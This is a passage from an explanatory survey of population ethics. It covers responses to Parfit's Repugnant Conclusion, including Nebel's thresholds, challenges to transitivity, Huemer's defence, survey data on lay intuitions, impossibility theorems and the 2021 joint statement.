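Parfit accepts that Raised A Plus is better than A, so he must deny that B is better than Raised A Plus. He proposes that the two are imprecisely equally good, because the best things in life are slightly worse in B. He concedes that this is not plausible in itself, but finds it less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. On his test, an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion.

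That is hard to accept. In the move to B, N people lose 2 each and a million times as many gain 4 each, so the total gain is two million times the total loss. In 1984, Parfit had thought that only an elitist could reject such a change. The appeal to the best things in life is more convincing in another of his cases, where the best-off fall from 200 to 2 and lose art, science and deep friendship. People who fall from 101 to 99 don't seem to lose anything comparable.

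### A total view without the Repugnant Conclusion

In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) keeps the total view but changes what it adds up. He gives each life two numbers instead of the single one used in the usual derivation of the Repugnant Conclusion. The first, *i*, measures important goods, which might include knowledge and friendship. The second, *t*, measures trivial goods such as mild pleasures. He adds up each kind separately. A life barely worth living has some trivial good but an *i* of zero.

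Ranking populations by *i* and using *t* only to break ties would make one excellent life better than any number of mediocre lives, which Nebel finds too extreme. The proposal therefore sets two thresholds, Δ for important goods and δ for trivial ones. Population X is at least as good as population Y if and only if one of these holds:

- *i*(X) − *i*(Y) > Δ.
- *i*(X) ≥ *i*(Y) and *t*(X) ≥ *t*(Y).
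- *i*(X) ≥ *i*(Y) and [*i*(X) − *i*(Y)] ÷ [*t*(Y) − *t*(X)] > Δ ÷ δ, where Y has more trivial good.

Suppose an excellent life contributes one unit of important good, a mediocre life contributes one unit of trivial good, Δ is 1,000 and δ is a million. Then ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. A single excellent life is better than 999 mediocre lives, but it is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as a million of them.

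Nebel shows why such gaps in the ranking are needed. If a million mediocre lives were at least as good as one excellent life, and the value of adding lives did not depend on who else exists, we could repeat the exchange ten billion times. Ten quadrillion mediocre lives would then be at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. To avoid this without ranking one excellent life above every number of mediocre lives, the total view must leave some populations unranked. Adding people whose lives contain only goods still makes an outcome better on this view, so at least one equalising step in the chain must fail to be an improvement, as in Parfit's theory.

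The theory also depends on what makes life good, so it does not help hedonists who think that enough of any pleasure can outweigh any other. If important goods can come in tiny amounts, a vast population whose members each have barely any of them could still outrank a small one whose members have a great deal. Nebel replies that some important goods, such as being sufficiently autonomous, may be all or nothing.

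Arrhenius has used the problem of the smooth range to argue against lexical views. As Nebel presents the argument, we imagine a series of kinds of life from excellent to mediocre, each only marginally worse than the one before. If some number of lives of the first kind is better than any number of the final kind, then some kind in the series must be superior in the same way to the next, which seems absurd. Nebel answers that this follows only if every pair of populations can be ranked. Imprecision in these rankings weakens the problem but doesn't remove it. Nebel accepts that the series must still contain a kind of life such that no number of lives of the next kind, even a trillion, would be better than a single life of that kind.

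Nebel compares this to the sorites paradox. The line between excellent lives and others is vague, and ordinary morality often gives great weight to vague distinctions, such as whether someone consented freely. The vagueness explains why we cannot find the break in the series, but not why such a slight difference between two lives should matter so much.

Huemer raised another problem, about risk. Suppose we can give either to a charity that will certainly bring many people trivial benefits or to one that has a tiny chance of producing an important good. On Nebel's view, we may always give to the second, however small the chance and however many people the first would help. Nebel admits that this may be too permissive, and he adds in a note that since writing the chapter he has come to seriously doubt whether incommensurable values are possible.

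### Giving up transitivity

Temkin and the philosopher Stuart Rachels argue that "better than" is not transitive. Their main examples are series like Parfit's. A period of torture seems less bad than a much longer period of slightly milder pain, which seems less bad than a much longer period of still milder pain, and so on. Yet the torture seems worse than any length of mild discomfort. If Temkin and Rachels are right, we can keep all three beliefs in the Mere Addition Paradox, as Rendall does.

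Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, replies that the goodness of an outcome depends on what that outcome is like in itself. Suppose we compare outcomes only by how they affect people who exist in both, and consider these three:

| Outcome | Tom lives to | Dick lives to | Harry lives to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 80 | never exists |
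| Second | 80 | never exists | 60 |
| Third | never exists | 60 | 80 |

The first outcome is worse than the second for Tom, the second is worse than the third for Harry, and the third is worse than the first for Dick. Compared this way, each outcome is worse than one of the others. Parfit thinks they are equally good, because in each of them one person lives to 80 and another to 60. He denies that outcomes can be better than each other in a circle, the way sports teams can beat each other.

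This reply assumes that each outcome has a goodness of its own, which Temkin thinks is often false. Parfit also objects on practical grounds that if "better than" is not transitive, a series of improvements could leave the world worse than it began. It would then be unclear which of those improvements we had reason to make.

Weakening transitivity may be enough to reconcile the three beliefs. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used automated theorem provers to test them, treating "not worse" as "at least as good". The beliefs contradict each other if the ranking of possible worlds is transitive, except on one definition of the best worlds that permits infinite series of ever better worlds. They are consistent if the ranking is merely acyclic, meaning that a series of improvements can never lead back to where it began. Quasi-transitivity,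 which requires only strict betterness to be transitive, also makes them consistent on two of the three definitions tested. A condition called interval order, which lets "equally good" fail to be transitive, does not make them consistent.

The result for quasi-transitivity relies on treating A, A+ and B as descriptions that more than one possible world can fit. If each is a single world, then A is better than B and B is better than A+, so A is better than A+, and the contradiction returns. Requiring only acyclicity avoids this contradiction but helps little with Parfit's second version. In that version, every step from A+ to New Z is an improvement, so anyone who also thinks that New Z is worse than A+ accepts a cycle, which acyclicity rules out.

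### Parfit's final paper

In the 2017 paper, which he submitted unfinished the day before he died, Parfit returns to the idea that an outcome is better if it benefits people more, counting a life worth living as a benefit to the person who has it. He had rejected this idea in 1984 because it seemed to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. He now proposes the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if the total benefit to everyone is greater, and in another way better if each person benefits more.

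For example, a million people might exist at level 1,000, or a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times the total benefit, but each person in the smaller one receives a thousand times as much. Parfit thinks the smaller population is better because the benefit to each person matters more than the total.

The principle does not specify how much more it matters. If a greater total can add value without limit, and can be traded against the benefit to each person, some still larger population at level 1 will be better. Parfit recognised that the principle could even be a premise in stronger arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid them, he relied on the further belief that no increase in the sum of benefits can make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives. He wrote that he had started to defend this belief elsewhere.

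He also said he had been wrong in 1984 to reject the principle about total benefits just because its conclusion seemed implausible, since implausibility alone does not defeat a strong argument. This is in tension with his 2016 reply to the case of Raised A Plus. There he rejected a premise, though he found it plausible in itself, because he found the Repugnant Conclusion harder to accept.

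## The case for accepting the conclusion, and the cost of avoiding it

Parfit's chain reaches Z through a long series of small changes. Huemer gets there in two steps in *In Defence of Repugnance*, and regards the result as a proof, not a paradox. He uses these worlds:

| World | People and welfare levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
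| Z | the same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument has three premises:

1. If everyone in a world becomes better off and extra people with worthwhile lives exist too, the world is better. Huemer calls this the Benign Addition Principle.
2. If two worlds contain the same people, and one has a higher total, a higher average and a more equal distribution of welfare, that one is better. The name for this is Non-anti-egalitarianism.
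3. "Better than" is transitive.

The first premise implies that A+ is better than A, and the second implies that Z is better than A+, so Z is better than A. The original people are better off in A+ than in A, as they are in Parfit's second version of the paradox, so it is hard to reply that A+ is merely no worse than A. Huemer adds that a suitable A+ exists even when total wellbeing is only slightly greater in Z than in A, so he takes the argument to support the total view itself.

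He defends the first premise by asking what the people concerned would prefer out of self-interest. The original million would prefer A+ because they gain a point, and the other 99 million would rather live at level 1 than not live at all. Someone who counts only people who exist in both worlds must still prefer A+, since it is better for all of them.

One can reject Huemer's second premise by denying that small gains to many people make up for very large losses to a few. In the move from A+ to Z, a million people fall from 101 to 3 and 99 million rise from 1 to 3. The gains add up to 198 million and the losses to 98 million, but the million people give up nearly everything that made their lives good so that the others can gain two points each. Huemer thinks the premise could be false only if equality were bad in itself, which almost nobody believes, but this objection doesn't depend on equality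 being bad. The objection is harder to make against Parfit's longer chain, because the best-off lose only a little at each step.

Huemer defends transitivity with an argument from combinations. Suppose there are four unrelated goods, and P is better than Q, Q is better than R, R is better than S, and S is better than P. Then P and R together are better than Q and S together, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together are also better than P and R together, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each pair would be better than the other, which is impossible. To avoid this contradiction, a critic of transitivity has to deny that two unrelated improvements always add up to an improvement.

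### Reasons to distrust the intuition about Z

Huemer's conclusion conflicts with a judgement that many people find obvious, so he tries to explain why they might be mistaken. When we compare A and Z, we may be asking which world we would rather live in. The answer depends on how well each person lives, regardless of how many people get to live. We are also bad at imagining large numbers, so the thought of a billion years of some pleasure moves us hardly more than the thought of a million.

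We also misjudge how small quantities add up. Huemer expects most people to guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick. It would be about 18 million miles thick. Finally, we may underrate the lives in Z. It is hard to tell a life at level 2 from one at level −1, and a life of uniform mild pleasure sounds boring and meaningless even when we stipulate that it is good.

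These points weaken the intuition without showing that Z is better. Everyone agrees that the thickness of paper adds up, but opponents of the total view deny that the value of lives adds up in the same way. If they are right, we are not mistaken in being unimpressed by Z's size.

Huemer also tests the intuition by changing the example. Fifty years of ecstasy may seem better than any amount of mild pleasure, but one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He thinks the second judgement is more reliable because we can grasp the periods involved. But someone who believes in lexical superiority can accept both judgements, since one second of ecstasy may be too little of the higher good to outweigh the mild pleasure.

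In another of Huemer's examples, Jon and Mary are wondering whether to have a third child, who would have a good life but make the two of them slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to. They have the child anyway, and twenty years later, at dinner, the friend says it would have been better if their daughter Sally had never been born. The first remark sounds reasonable and the second offensive, though the friend is making the same claim both times. Huemer concludes that we are biased towards people who actually exist. The second remark may offend partly because it is rude, which it could be even if it were true. But the example does suggest that we dismiss the value of a possible life more easily than we would if we knew the person.

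### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

A different defence accepts our judgements about good and bad lives, but questions where ordinary lives fall on the scale. Ryberg's *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?* (1996) suggests that the conclusion is acceptable. Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö think that even privileged people in rich countries typically have lives only barely worth living. Tännsjö's *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) suggests that the ups and downs of an ordinary life might add up to just +1, and that many ordinary lives might be below zero. If they are right, Z would look much like a prosperous society today, but vastly larger.

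Petersen collects several objections in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*. The philosopher Nils Holtug pointed out that his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living, which could not be true if it were already just above zero. Tännsjö had replied to such cases that disabled people often told him that, once they had adapted, their lives were no worse than before their accident. Petersen accepts that many people adapt but doubts that everyone does. He taught philosophy to mentally ill people at a day centre, and those he talked to said that their lives were significantly worse than before their illness but, with treatment, still worth living.

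Petersen also distinguishes two meanings of "barely worth living". A life might be barely good each day, which adds up to a good deal over eighty years, or its lifetime total might be barely above zero. Tännsjö's comparison is more convincing for some lives of the second kind than for others. For example, a life that is neutral except for one brief pleasure has a total just above zero, but it does not resemble the life of a prosperous Scandinavian.

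Holtug and Arrhenius raise the more basic objection that the conclusion compares Z with A, not with us. Arrhenius asks whether, if Tännsjö is right about our lives, it would be better for humanity to grow enormously at its present level of welfare or to stay the same size and become very much happier. He thinks the second is obviously better. Petersen is less sure, and compares the choice to one between giving an elderly father a drug that would make him very happy for fifty more years and having a child with an ordinary life. Still, even if Z is pleasant enough, it doesn't follow that Z is better than A.

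Tännsjö answers that if our lives are like those in Z, we can hardly imagine the lives in A. He thinks the intuition fades when we try to make them concrete. A's inhabitants might be ten billion blue whales, always well fed and never worried, who each accumulate 1,000 units of happiness over eighty years. Z's might be ordinary people who end up with 1 unit each. It is no longer clear that A is better. Tännsjö holds that we should count the intuition as evidence against the total view only if it holds in every such version. This demand seems too strong, because the Repugnant Conclusion is about *any* population of excellent lives. As he concedes, a single version of A that no Z could surpass would make the conclusion false.

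### How lay people judge such cases

Philosophers' intuitions might be unusual, and Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested those of the American public in nine experiments. In one, 461 people compared civilisations on a scale from −100 to +100. They were to assume that neither civilisation had problems with resources or overpopulation. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at the top or the bottom of the scale, and the other was larger but less extreme. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard. These are the average ratings for the happy civilisations, where 1 means that the smaller one is definitely better, 4 that they are equally good, and 7 that the larger one is definitely better:

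| Larger civilisation | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants would accept somewhat less happiness per person in exchange for a larger population, but only up to a point. They preferred a thousand of the happiest people to a billion people at +50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. The experiment did not test the Repugnant Conclusion itself, because no one in these examples is close to zero. But Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also reject a vast population at +1.

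Reflection moved the answers towards the total view, as Huemer would expect. He could also point to the 96 of 622 recruits, excluded by the researchers, who thought that someone at zero would be extremely unhappy, although the instructions described zero as neutral. If readers of Parfit make a milder version of the same mistake, Z will seem worse to them than it is.

Another experiment, with 482 people, tested something close to the first step of the Mere Addition Paradox. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus a separate group of 1,000 at a lower level, so far away that the two groups would never meet. When the extra people were at +10, the average rating was 2.71 for gut reactions and 3.39 after reflection, so participants tended to think the addition made things worse. At +50, the average after reflection was 3.86, close to indifference. Parfit expected most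 people to accept that A+ is not worse than A, and these results only partly support him.

But the same participants were inconsistent. Asked in general terms, they said it was good for happy people to come into existence even if they were less happy than the average. And those who judged miserable populations tended to think that adding 1,000 people at −90 to a population of 1,000 at −100 would improve it, which almost no philosopher accepts. This response suggests that people tend to compare averages even where averages are plainly the wrong guide, which makes their verdict on the happy civilisations less trustworthy too. In a 2025 review of the study, *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers judged the statistics valid but noted that framing effects are hard to avoid in such surveys and that some results seem contradictory.

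### An impossibility theorem

Whatever the evidence from intuition, someone who rejects the conclusion needs another way of ranking populations. Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking can satisfy everything we would want from it. Arrhenius, Segerberg and Sliwinski (2003), in *The very repugnant conclusion*, present one with five conditions:

| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
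| Egalitarian Dominance | If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. |
| Dominance Addition | Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse. |
| Non-Elitism | If one better-off person loses slightly, and enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level, the result is at least as good. |
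| General Non-Extreme Priority | For some number of people, keeping them all at a very high level instead of a barely positive one is at least as good as a slight gain for one other person. |
| Avoidance of the Very Repugnant Conclusion | Misery for some, plus enough lives barely worth living, is not always better than excellent lives for everyone. |

Roughly, Dominance Addition brings in people with poor lives, and Non-Elitism lets the best lives get gradually worse in return for gains to more people. General Non-Extreme Priority lets a few people become miserable if enough others gain a great deal. Together they lead to the outcome that the fifth condition forbids.

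That outcome, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, is also an objection to the total view, which satisfies the other four conditions. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living will outweigh any amount of suffering. Suppose one population has ten billion people at level 100, for a total of one trillion. A second has ten billion people in torment at −100 and more than two trillion people at level 1. The second population has the greater total, so on the total view it is better.

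Tännsjö replies that a life can have very low welfare without containing any torment. It might be like an ordinary life but slightly worse than nothing, and last for many hundreds of years. But the conclusion applies to every kind of very bad life, including lives of constant agony. Tännsjö allows that this version may seem repugnant, and says that anyone troubled by it can give extra weight to intense suffering. In the example above, counting suffering tenfold raises the number of lives needed at level 1 from two trillion to eleven trillion, but the conclusion still follows.

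The alternatives also have implausible implications. Critical-level theories violate Dominance Addition and imply that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is worse than a world of torment. With a critical level of 10, a million people at −100 have a value of −110 million, as do 22 million people at level 5. Adding one more person at level 5 therefore makes the second world worse. Narveson holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. As Huemer points out, this implies that we would improve the world by making existing people slightly happier and creating ten billion others who live in constant agony.

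### Do rival theories avoid the conclusion?

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, argue that most rivals of the total view do not even avoid what they were meant to avoid. Parfit compares A and Z as complete worlds, but in real life any new population joins people who exist or have existed already. This makes no difference to how the total view ranks the additions, but it can reverse the ranking on the average principle. The following numbers illustrate three kinds of choice they describe:

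| People who exist anyway | Average after adding 10 billion at 100 | Alternative addition | Average after the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 trillion at 1 | 1 |
| 1 quadrillion at 0 | 0.001 | 2 trillion at 1 | 0.002 |
| 1 quadrillion at −1 | −0.999 | 1 quadrillion at 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the average principle favours the excellent lives. In the second, it favours lives barely worth living, because both groups are tiny compared with the existing population and the larger group raises the average more. In the third row, it even favours people whose lives are worth nothing to them. The total view does not, because those people add nothing to the total.

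Budolfson and Spears count a theory as implying the Repugnant Conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives, there is some existing population to which adding enough lives barely worth living would be better than adding the excellent ones. They prove that a wide range of theories have this implication, including the average principle and theories on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. These theories also favour adding the lives barely worth living even when people in misery are added too, as in the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The proof assumes that if we keep adding people at one level of wellbeing, the whole population eventually counts as about that well off. A theory can reject this assumption only by letting a tiny fraction of people matter more than nearly everyone else.

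Theories of lexical superiority do avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Budolfson and Spears object that on such a theory, one extra minute of opera for one person can outweigh lifelong severe pain for everyone else. Their objection applies to theories on which the slightest gain in a higher good is decisive. Nebel's thresholds would avoid this verdict, but if the pain counts only as a loss of trivial good, they leave the two populations unranked, an unsatisfying result.

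Tarsney and Thomas reach a similar result in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. They prove that as the population unaffected by a choice grows, the average principle comes to agree with a critical-level theory whose critical level is the average welfare of that population. If this average is zero, adding enough lives at level 1 is better than adding ten billion at level 100, a verdict known as Repugnant Addition. If the average is 50, adding the ten billion is better. The unaffected population is certainly large, since it includes past people and, at any one time, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. Its average welfare is much harder to estimate than its size.

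These results also matter in practice. Even an averagist can have reason to want a larger population. Budolfson and Spears note that if future people will be better off than past people, more of them would raise the average across history, even if each were slightly worse off than they would otherwise be. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at level 20. If another 100 billion live at 60, the overall average is 40. If 300 billion live at 55 instead, it is about 46.

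Budolfson and Spears conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion counts against no theory, since no plausible theory avoids it. But a fault that many theories share can still be a fault in each of them. It no longer helps us choose between them, but it may mean that they are all false. The fault also differs somewhat between theories. An averagist still ranks A above Z when no one else ever lives, and prefers adding Z's people to adding A's only if a huge, badly off population also exists. The problem there is arguably the familiar one that the welfare of distant strangers, such as the ancient Egyptians, affects whether new lives make things better. A critic can reject the average principle for that reason and the total view for its ranking of A and Z.

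### The 2021 statement

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers signed a joint statement on how much weight the conclusion should carry. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three points:

1. Implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate.
2. The fact that many plausible principles lead to it is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
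3. Other features of a theory matter too, and may be decisive.

The signatories denied only that a theory must avoid the conclusion. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they left open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

Their reasons differed, and some rejected arguments that others accepted. Some distrusted the intuition, as Huemer does, or read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others thought the conclusion might never matter in practice, because no real choice involves a population like Z. Some doubted that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the comparison. Others argued, on person-affecting grounds, that there may be no reason to prefer A if it would contain different people and a life barely worth living is the best that each person in Z could have.

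The statement mostly summarises arguments that its signatories, including Tännsjö, Tarsney, Budolfson and Spears, and others had already published, so their agreement adds little to the arguments themselves. Their agreement does count against treating the Repugnant Conclusion as an automatic refutation of any theory that implies it, which much of the field had done since 1984. Someone can accept the statement's first point and still think the conclusion is a serious drawback, as long as they are willing to compare it with the drawbacks of the alternatives.
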